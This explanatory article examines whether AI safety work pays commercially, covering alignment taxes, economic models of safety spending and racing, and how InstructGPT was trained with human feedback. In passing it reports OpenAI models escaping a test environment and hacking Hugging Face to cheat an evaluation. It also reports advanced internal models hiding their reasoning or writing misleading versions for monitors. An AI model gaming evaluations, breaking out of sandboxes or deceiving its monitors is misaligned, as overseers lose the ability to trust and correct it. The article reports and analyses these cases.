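# AI safety as a commercial advantage: the argument, the costs and the record of AI companies

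## What it means to say that AI safety pays

AI safety work is the research, testing, training and product limits meant to stop AI systems from causing harm. Much of it happens inside companies that sell AI, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google, Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Elon Musk's xAI. These companies answer to investors and compete for customers, so how much safety work they do depends partly on whether it helps or hurts their business.

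Some people in the industry hold that safety helps a company commercially. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company aims to show that a developer can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies come to compete on safety. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". Others answer that caution delays launches and leaves the market to bolder rivals, and some of Amodei's remarks support this view too. In a podcast interview covered in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he described intense commercial pressure and said that Anthropic's safety work makes it harder to bear. He has also said that if the company sat on the sidelines it would "lose and stop existing".

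Safety work may win a company a bank's business and also cost it three months of sales. Whether it pays depends on which safety work the company does, which customers it serves, and who would have suffered the harm that the work prevents.

### Where the money could come from

The most direct commercial gain from safety work is a better product. Part of that work is alignment, which means making an AI system do what its developers and users intend, and buyers want that anyway. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract, for example, needs a model that doesn't invent clauses. The standard example of alignment work that improves the product is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's business in the Americas, said in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) that many customers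 prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they asked.

Trust can also bring in buyers who would otherwise stay away. A partnership manager at Salesforce, which sells business software, told Kahn that the company moved closer to Anthropic because its customers in finance and health care pushed for it. Those customers thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Salesforce and Anthropic both benefit from this account, so it is weaker evidence than a customer's purchasing records would be. *Making AI trustworthy does not constrain growth*, a September 2026 opinion piece in The Business Times, adds that better alignment by the developer is not enough to persuade a chief executive to connect an AI agent to the payroll. The buyer also wants transparency and controls over what the agent can access.

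Safety can also pay by preventing losses from lawsuits, recalls and bans. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors over its use of pirated libraries of books. Kahn thinks a defeat in court might have bankrupted it. Copyright is at the edge of what most people mean by AI safety, but the mechanism is the same, since checking the training data beforehand would presumably have cost far less. Managers tend to undervalue this gain because an avoided disaster does not appear in the accounts. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* describes the problem as one of timing. YouTube, Microsoft and Amazon probably wish they had paid for more precautions, if only to avoid the bad publicity. Before a launch, however, companies see more vividly the danger of a faster rival and the chance that the precautions will turn out to be unnecessary.

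The last gain is easier access to skilled staff, licences to operate and public tolerance, which money alone does not buy. The clearest example is OpenAI, which lost skilled staff. Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left partly because they thought it put commercial products ahead of safety. They founded Anthropic, which by 2025 was earning more than OpenAI from selling businesses direct access to its models. Political tolerance is less dependable. Anthropic's reputation for caution gained it customers but lost it support in Washington. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of playing up threats to win rules that it was best placed to obey, and Kahn found officials in the Trump administration ranging from sceptical to hostile.

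### What caution costs

Executives complain most about the delay that safety work causes. Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's safety research, described this delay in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written when ChatGPT was new. Turning the raw model GPT-3 into one that followed instructions took about nine months of collecting examples, training, testing and debugging. With the data and code already in place, OpenAI could later do the same job in about three months. Each day of that work loses the company revenue if customers would have paid for the model as it stood. Such delays continue. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had put off pretraining, the first stage of building a model, to allow for more security.

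A cautious product also refuses some legitimate requests, which makes it less useful to the people making them, whatever the reason for the refusal. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative limits, and Leike acknowledges that these made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes.

Safety work takes computing power and staff that could have gone into making the model more capable. Leike guesses that the work on InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3, cost roughly 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, so the share could shrink as models grow, though he expects companies to spend more on aligning models they have invested more in.

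Safety measures may also drive customers away. DALL·E 2's competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer limits and found more users, though Leike calls this a correlation because the products differed in other ways. He thinks the danger is greatest for models that software developers rent through a programming interface, because switching to a rival is easy and being even 10% more expensive might drive away many customers in the long run. Business buyers may accept a larger price difference. Kahn reports that most enterprises in late 2025 were willing to pay extra for a slight edge in accuracy, even though rival models were considerably cheaper than Claude. But they might not pay the same premium for a safeguard that protects somebody else.

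### Who suffers the harm

Who is harmed matters a great deal to the argument. Some harm falls on the customer who buys or uses an AI system, such as a wrong answer, a leak of company data or an embarrassing reply to a client. Customers who suffer such harm can complain, switch supplier or sue, so a company that wants to keep them has a reason to prevent it even if its managers care only about profit.

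Economists call harm to people outside a sale an externality. Anthropic's investigators found Chinese hackers using Claude to break into critical infrastructure networks in Vietnam, and North Korean fraudsters using it to get IT jobs at American companies. The product worked for these users, and their victims had no contract with Anthropic to cancel. A company that stops such users loses their fees and has to pay investigators, while most of the benefit goes to third parties.

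This kind of harm can happen without a malicious user. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation, according to an OpenAI statement cited in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The developer bears a cost for such harm only if a court, a regulator or an angry public imposes one. Members of Congress called for oversight of the AI laboratories after Mills's report on unsafe internal models appeared in November 2026. Oversight is one way to impose that cost, though a slow and uncertain one.

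Companies also hold products back out of reputational caution, the fear that a product's failures will embarrass the company, whether or not they would hurt anyone. From outside, this can look like concern for safety, and the two often lead to the same delay, but they can also lead to different decisions.

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the vending machines at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. The model failed to raise prices on popular items and told staff to pay into an account that did not exist. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers, and it stocked expensive, useless tungsten cubes. The failure was embarrassing and became an office joke, but the company lost only a little money.

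Mills describes unreleased models, one of which an Anthropic mathematician used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been unsolved for more than 150 years. No company would be embarrassed to sell a model that capable. But people familiar with the most advanced internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that some hide their reasoning entirely, or write out a misleading version to satisfy the humans who monitor them. A company that screens its products for embarrassment would catch the tungsten cubes but could easily miss this concealment.

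### The alignment tax

An alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra money, time or lost performance involved in making an AI system aligned rather than building an unaligned alternative. The computer scientist Paul Christiano used the phrase in a 2019 talk, the earliest use recorded in Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax*, and credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's entry *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, alignment doesn't reduce performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, an aligned system loses all its performance. According to the EA Forum's summary, Christiano thought a tax between these extremes could be dealt with either by getting it paid, for instance by persuading or coordinating companies, or by doing research to reduce it.

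Leike's essay splits the tax into three parts. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it. A time-to-deployment tax is the time between having a raw model and having one aligned well enough to release. Kokotajlo (2020) had drawn a similar division in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, asking whether a safe system can match its rivals on performance, cost and date.

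Leike also proposes a way to measure lost performance. Suppose the unaligned model scores *Z* on some task and the aligned model scores less. One can often recover the loss by using more computing power when the model is run, for example by having it write several answers and keeping the best. If the aligned model needs *T*% more computing power to reach *Z*, the tax is *T*%. A model that must always write two answers instead of one carries a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 answers per task, a tax of 30%. (Leike's essay gives 40% for this case because it counts all four answers as extra, though one would have been written anyway.) Because computing power has a market price, a manager can compare the tax with the revenue that alignment brings in.

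Recent experiments on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, show that the performance tax can be large. *Safety Tax* (2025) further trained models that had already learned to reason, using examples of safe behaviour. Training on a set of refusals called DirectRefusal made two models less harmful but cut their reasoning accuracy by 15.16 and 14.64 points. Training on another data set, SafeChain, reduced accuracy less but also improved safety less.

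The size of the tax depends heavily on the method, though. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) blames the training examples, which usually come from another model or from human writers and so differ from the way the model in training would put things. Rewriting the DirectRefusal examples to match the model's own style improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% over ordinary training on the same set, and the safety gains remained. Across the experiments, the further the examples lay from the model's own habits, the more reasoning it lost. A still newer method, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), picks training problems of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for results that a program can check. The paper defines the tax on reasoning as

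$$\text{tax} = \max\bigl(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\bigr)$$

where $J(\theta_0)$ is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and $J(\theta)$ its performance afterwards. If safety training leaves reasoning as good as before, or better, the tax is zero.

A heavy performance tax is therefore not inevitable, though some of it may remain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the methods then available reduced the loss but left a slight drawback. Finding better methods also means paying researchers, which moves part of the cost from Leike's performance tax to his development tax.

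### Making safety the profitable choice

Some alignment techniques may improve the product, which researchers call a negative alignment tax. People at Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, define a related term, "alignment windfall", as an investment that a company expects to help with aligning very powerful future AI and also to raise its profits over the next 3 to 12 months. A technique might improve the product without being a windfall, if it costs more to develop than the improvement earns.

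Elicit presents its own product as a windfall. Its users' reputations depend on the claims they take from it, so an answer that is only plausible is no use to them. The software therefore breaks a research task into small steps that people can inspect, instead of giving the whole task to one large, opaque model. The wider argument is that companies look for profit only among the techniques they know about. Start-ups think a few months ahead and keep their discoveries secret, so outsiders who find and publicise windfalls can change what gets built. Governments can also influence what companies build by making the unsafe option more expensive.

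AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, compares this with clean energy. For decades solar power was expensive, and people chose it on principle. But the price of solar panels fell from about 100 dollars a watt in the 1970s to under 30 cents, and in 2015 the conservative city of Georgetown, Texas, chose wind and solar because they were cheaper and their prices were more stable. AE Studio expects aligned AI to follow the same path if governments and investors fund neglected research now. It found support among alignment researchers, more than a hundred of whom generally disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. Critics pointed out that almost anybody would reject a statement that strong.

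The comparison with solar power has a weakness that matters more than the survey. A solar panel bought for its low price still cuts smoke from power stations, but when an alignment technique wins on price, that shows only that buyers like the result, not that the technique makes AI safer. Companies may also present ordinary product improvements as progress on safety, which is known as safetywashing, and a government that subsidised alignment research would have to tell the two apart.

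Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, disputes the assumption that any tax is fatal. He argues that safety limits particular capabilities rather than capability as a whole, and that some of these limits make a product more valuable. A raw language model can produce almost any text, most of it useless to a business, and restricting it to helpful answers makes it worth money. Other limits lose a developer almost nothing, because no customer today would pay for, say, a system that plans billions of years ahead. Millidge also argues that small taxes are tolerable unless the market is extremely efficient, and he expected AI to become a comfortable oligopoly of a few large companies. He adds that governments can impose the tax on every company, as they do in nuclear power.

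Millidge's forecast of a comfortable oligopoly looks doubtful. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that by early 2026 one or another of the four big developers seemed to release a new model every couple of months. But Millidge also noticed that companies were holding back strong models, and they still are. Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases further. Companies in that position have some room to pay for caution, but employees who know the models told Mills they fear executives will choose profits instead.

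The main objection to all these proposals is that a technique that pays for itself may not be the one that prevents the worst outcomes. One problem is that the tax depends on what the trained model is compared with. RLHF has a negative tax relative to the raw model. But a company could use the same method to reward only helpfulness and ignore harm, and that version might sell better still. The safety part of the training may well have a positive tax relative to the most profitable alternative. Leike also concedes that customers' preference for InstructGPT over raw models is not evidence about the content restrictions that a company adds on top, which may reduce performance.

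Training on human ratings teaches a model to avoid answers that people recognise as bad, which covers most of what a customer would complain about. It does much less against a model that can deceive its raters, and Leike expected even then that developers would have to replace their techniques once models took on tasks too hard for humans to judge. AE Studio grants that the profitable methods found so far are very unlikely to be enough for systems far more intelligent than people. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than humans "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", at which point many existing safeguards stop working. Buyers cannot tell whether a developer has solved that problem, so they can hardly pay extra for the solution. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

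## What economic models predict about company spending on safety

Suppose a company has an AI model ready to sell and could spend another three months testing it. (The figures here are invented.) The delay would cost the company $3 billion in profit and would cut the chance of a serious accident from 10% to 4%. Such an accident would cost the company $20 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, and everyone else $200 billion.

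Waiting lowers the chance of an accident by 6 percentage points, so the company's expected saving is 6% of its own loss:

$$0.06 \times \$20\text{ billion} = \$1.2\text{ billion}$$

That is less than the $3 billion the delay costs, so a company that cares only about profit launches at once. For society as a whole, the expected saving is much larger:

$$0.06 \times (\$20\text{ billion} + \$200\text{ billion}) = \$13.2\text{ billion}$$

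Better testing would not change the company's decision. Even if three months of work removed the risk entirely, the company would save only 10% of $20 billion, or $2 billion.

Making the company pay for some of the damage to others could change its mind. If it has to pay a share *s* of their losses, waiting becomes profitable when

$$0.06 \times (20 + 200s) > 3, \quad\text{so}\quad 20 + 200s > 50, \quad\text{so}\quad s > 0.15.$$

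The company therefore waits if it expects to pay more than $30 billion, which is 15% of other people's losses. But a company worth $40 billion can't lose more than that, whatever a court awards, and 6% of $40 billion is only $2.4 billion, so it would still launch. This limit on what a company can pay is one argument for compulsory insurance.

The example leaves out what customers lose when a useful product arrives late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a company without rivals chooses the best launch date for society when the harm to others divided by the company's own liability equals the benefit to customers divided by the company's profit. In the example, the first ratio is 200 to 20, or ten to one. If the delay also cost customers ten times what it cost the company, or $30 billion, society would lose $33 billion to save $13.2 billion, and launching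 at once would be better for society as a whole. A company that ignores harm to others doesn't always launch too early, because it also ignores benefits that it can't charge for.

### When markets, courts and regulators reward safety

The $20 billion and the 15% represent pressures that may be strong or weak in practice. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines three of them: markets, liability law and regulation. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. Markets reward safety when companies and buyers both know how safe a product is and buyers will pay less for a dangerous one. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), gives the example of a car without working brakes, which nobody would pay much for. Liability and regulation matter most where buyers lack this information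 or where the product harms people who didn't buy it.

Askell and colleagues argue that all of these pressures are likely to be weaker for AI than for older products. Buyers can't inspect a neural network, and its developer may not understand it well either. In the worked example, if an overconfident company put the chance of an accident at 3% when it was really 10%, it would not wait even under a rule that made it pay 15% of others' losses. Buyers could watch for failures after the launch, but that would be too late if the first failure were catastrophic.

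The paper illustrates externalities with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. A court can trace a crash to a car, but it would have much more trouble deciding which AI company should pay for a general loss of trust in what people read online. Regulation could address such harms, but regulators need detailed knowledge of a technology that changes quickly, and AI companies can move to another country fairly easily.

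Competition can also lead companies to spend less on safety. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals are more likely to finish behind it, so they have a reason to cut theirs too. They may all end up in much the same order as before, but with more dangerous products. Economists call this a collective action problem because each company would prefer that everyone took care but doesn't want to be the only one. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, haven't cut their safety work in the same way. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for much of the harm their failures cause.

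A rule that binds everyone who wants to sell in a market can remove the fear of being undercut. OpenAI points out that when the European Union required lead-free solder in electronics, manufacturers that complied had little to fear from those that didn't, because products that broke the rule could not be sold there. An industry may also police itself if a disaster at one company would hurt all of them. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear companies set up and paid for their own safety inspectorate.

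The argument about racing depends on a large reward for being first, and Askell and colleagues admit that AI may not offer one. Companies that arrive later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries suggest that entering later is often better. Askell and colleagues also don't believe that AI companies care only about profit. They assume this to examine a bad case, and warn that treating companies as if they care only about profit can help make them behave that way.

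### Spending on everyday errors

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of competition. For example, several travel agencies might rent the same language model to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the agencies and the model's provider can reduce such errors by paying for more safety training.

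The model is a game with four stages:

1. The provider enters the market and decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much additional safety training to buy for its own version.
4. The agencies compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

Everyone tries to maximise profit and can foresee the later stages, so Tsoy solves the game backwards. At the last stage, what matters to an agency is its cost per unit sold:

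$$c = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

- *c* is the agency's cost per unit, including the cost of accidents.
- *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model.
- *b* is the penalty for imperfect safety training. It is large when errors are expensive.
- *n* is the effective number of safety training examples.
- *β* (beta) measures how quickly extra examples reduce the penalty. If *β* is 0.5, an agency needs four times as many examples to halve it.

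The agency's own examples count in full towards *n* because they come from its business. The provider's examples count for less because they are more general. If the provider buys *p* examples, they are worth $(p+1)^{\rho}$ of the agency's own, where *ρ* (rho) lies between 0 and 1. For example, with *ρ* at 0.5, 9,999 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the agency's.

An agency keeps buying examples until the next one costs as much as it saves. If each example costs *λ* (lambda), and *A* is the profit the agency loses when its unit cost rises by one, that point is

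$$\frac{\beta A b}{n^{\beta+1}} = \lambda, \quad\text{which gives}\quad n = \left(\frac{\beta A b}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

The agency buys only what it needs to reach this number after counting the provider's contribution, so it spends more when accidents are expensive or *A* is large.

Competition makes *A* larger than it would be if the agencies acted together. An agency with lower costs can sell more, and some of its new customers come from its rivals. The agency counts all of that as profit, although for the industry part of it has only changed hands. Tsoy's formulas imply that *A* exceeds the value that is best for industry profit by a factor of

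$$\frac{2 + \gamma(m-2)}{2 - \gamma}$$

where *m* is the number of agencies and *γ* (gamma) measures how similar their services are, from 0 to 1. With *γ* at 0.5, the factor is 1.33 for two agencies and 2.33 for five. If *β* is 1, two agencies aim for about 15% more safety training than would suit the industry, and five aim for about 53% more. If *γ* were zero, the agencies would not be competing and the extra spending would disappear.

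Spending more on safety than is best for industry profit isn't necessarily spending too much. Tsoy also compares the agencies' spending with the level that maximizes market welfare, which is industry profit plus the benefit customers get from what they buy. Two agencies never spend more than this level, and five do so only if their services are fairly similar, with *γ* above about 0.6. Even market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. Adding competitors doesn't always increase safety spending, because competition also reduces profits, and an agency that sells less gains less from each cut in its costs.

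The provider, by contrast, may invest too little in safety. Its safety training helps every agency, but the provider earns a return only through fees, and each agency keeps part of the gain when it negotiates its fee. Suppose the provider captures half the gain, charges a flat subscription, and sells to agencies that still buy some examples of their own. With *ρ* at 0.5, it buys only about a quarter as many examples as would maximize industry profit. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but they bargain separately, so nobody arranges this. Tsoy says only "may" because the agencies' rivalry also makes them willing to pay more for a safer model, which raises the provider's spending.

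A minimum safety standard for the agencies has no effect if they already meet it. If they don't, total safety training rises and the provider doesn't cut its share. A minimum for the provider makes the agencies buy less safety training themselves, but never by enough to reduce the total. Up to a point, a standard for the provider can also raise the industry's profits, since it makes the provider do training that the agencies would have liked to pay for. Standards that are too strict reduce profits so much that agencies stop using the model or the provider leaves the market. These results assume perfect enforcement. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues (2025), with one provider and one customer, weak regulation could reduce safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

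Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophes. Accidents matter in the model because they damage an agency's reputation or lead to a fine. When harm to outsiders does neither, *b* is close to zero and the agency has little reason to spend on safety. The model also assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful, so it can account for the performance losses that researchers have measured in reasoning models only as part of *a*.

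### Racing to build AGI

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) covers the case that Tsoy leaves out. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hits everyone.

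When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger part of them goes to speed. An invented example, much simpler than the economists' model, shows why. Suppose an industry has 100 engineers working on speed, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of them. With two firms, each has 50. If one moves an engineer from safety to speed, it has 51 of 101, and its chance rises by about half a percentage point. With ten firms, each has 10, and the same move gives a firm 11 of 101, raising its chance by nearly a full point. The firm also has less reason to keep that engineer on safety, because its chance of winning the prize that safety protects is 10% instead of 50%.

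Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a certain number of firms, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explained to her university's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while spending billions on the technology. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, or for the coordinated slowdown that several of them endorsed in 2026, because a rule that applies to every firm relieves the pressure to race.

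More money or computing power for each firm always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the same threshold. With few firms in the race, the extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm has more to spend on both speed and safety, but with many firms they increase the danger. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is close to the reverse of what competition authorities usually want.

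Economists disagree about how much one company's caution would slow its rivals. UChicago Harris reports that if a firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a much weaker effect. Rivals slow only part of the way, and may not always slow even that much.

Gan also gives a numerical example in which more time reduces the chance of catastrophe much more than a larger share of computing power for safety does. The example starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with three companies and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Its numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on the share of computing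 power used for research would stretch this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If every company instead raised the safety share of its computing power from 5% to 25% and kept racing, the chance would fall only to about 54%.

Gan separates two reasons companies rush. Each company considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates, and each wants to win the prize first. The desire to win accounts for about 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and a common limit, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%. A liability rule like the one in the worked example makes a catastrophe more expensive for the company but leaves the prize as attractive as before.

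But danger can also make companies more careful. In the Chicago model, each firm chooses once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed as they watch each other and as safety research advances. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and a leader too far ahead of safety research pauses out of self-interest. This restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide what their unreleased models can do, because a firm that abandons restraint can build up a lead before its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), found that if a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes.

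### Why the predictions differ

Competition leads the travel agencies in Tsoy's model to spend more on safety, but it leads the firms in the Chicago model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, to spend less. One reason is that safety training lowers an agency's costs and helps it take customers from its rivals, while safety in the Chicago model uses up resources that a firm could have used to win the race. Another is that an agency can buy as many training examples as it likes at a constant price, whereas a racing firm has a limited budget and must spend a dollar less on speed for every dollar it spends on safety.

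The models also differ in who bears the harm and how the rewards are divided. An agency bears the losses from its own chatbot's mistakes and keeps the benefit of avoiding them. Doom harms every firm, including the careful ones, so a firm that prevents it mostly protects others. An agency that is slightly slower or more expensive than its rivals loses some sales, while a firm that reaches AGI second may lose nearly everything.

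An AI company can face both situations at once, because correct answers win customers but tests for catastrophic risks mostly don't. The size of the reward for being first matters a great deal. Choi and colleagues expect it to be large, because early users supply data that improves the model and find it hard to leave an AI assistant that has learned their habits. They quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as saying that market leaders "benefit from self-reinforcing dynamics that reward winners". Leike's view that software developers can switch models easily suggests a smaller reward, at least in that part of the market.

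Choi and colleagues also describe a case in which competition makes companies too slow to launch. If two companies' systems are built in similar ways, both learn from the first launch whether the technology is safe. Each may then wait for the other to take the risk, even when their joint profits would be higher if both launched.

### Evidence from a laboratory race

Economists have many more models of the AI race than observations of it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, write that direct empirical evidence "remains limited". Their own evidence comes from a laboratory game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward. An Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of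 a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be. The players' general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. Looking through the data afterwards, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their opponent had done so, and that players who had fallen behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

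The first of these patterns held in every version of the analysis, but the second was weaker. In the fullest version, the effect of race position among pairs who had both just played Safe was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). The players were also individuals risking their own winnings in a short game, and nobody outside the game could lose anything, so the experiment can't show how a company weighs harm to others.

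## InstructGPT: safety training that made a better product

In January 2022 OpenAI replaced GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a model it had trained with human feedback, as the default for developers using its API. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presents this as the first use of the company's alignment research in a product. By the end of that year OpenAI had also used the same kind of training in ChatGPT. This is the strongest case that safety work can create commercial value, because researchers trying to solve a safety problem produced something that customers wanted.

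The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), began with games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues looked for a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write as formulas. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and included Dario Amodei. They showed people pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and asked which was better. Using these answers, they trained systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots, although people judged less than 1% of what the systems did. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano recalled that most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. He wanted to show that it could work, so that people could move on to harder problems,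 such as supervising an AI whose work humans can't easily judge.

### How the training works

GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word in internet text, which is a different task from answering a question. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike gave the example of asking for an explanation of the Moon landing for a six-year-old. GPT-3 might bring up gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting how a random web page would continue. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

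*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and the rest from customers trying out an earlier version of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website.

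The contractors then ranked the model's answers instead of writing their own. Each of about 33,000 prompts had between four and nine answers to rank. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons, one for each possible pair.

OpenAI used the comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers A is

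$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely. No person had to read them. But a reward model only approximates what the contractors like, and a model that pursues the score too hard can find answers that score well without being good. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty when the model drifted away from the version trained on demonstrations:

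$$\text{reward} = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that the earlier version would have given it. The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If the model in training is ten times as likely as the earlier version to give an answer, the penalty lowers that answer's score by about 2.3*β*.

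### What the raters preferred

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the training-data supplier Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a test of spotting harmful and sensitive material. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and any two of them agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the training aligned the model with this small group, and with the researchers who wrote the group's instructions, rather than with humanity. The raters' tastes were not unusual, though, since a separate group of contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original raters did.

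The raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When OpenAI gave the full-sized model the same training, the raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

Training InstructGPT took little computing power compared with GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days and the imitation stage 4.9, while GPT-3 had taken 3,640. A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer that performs a thousand trillion operations a second. Leike guessed that the whole project cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, which suggests that most of the expense was people's time. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers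 had, spending more on alignment was then a better investment than a larger model.

Customers also got a more reliable product. In tasks such as summarising a document, where the answer should contain only what is in the text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

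The first version of the training did have an alignment tax. The model got worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. To counter this, OpenAI mixed in some of the original internet text during reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for still predicting it well. This reduced the declines on every test without changing the raters' preferences much, and on HellaSwag the model overtook GPT-3. It remained behind GPT-3 on translation, DROP and a version of SQuAD. Strengthening the penalty *β* instead worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and still did not fully restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP.

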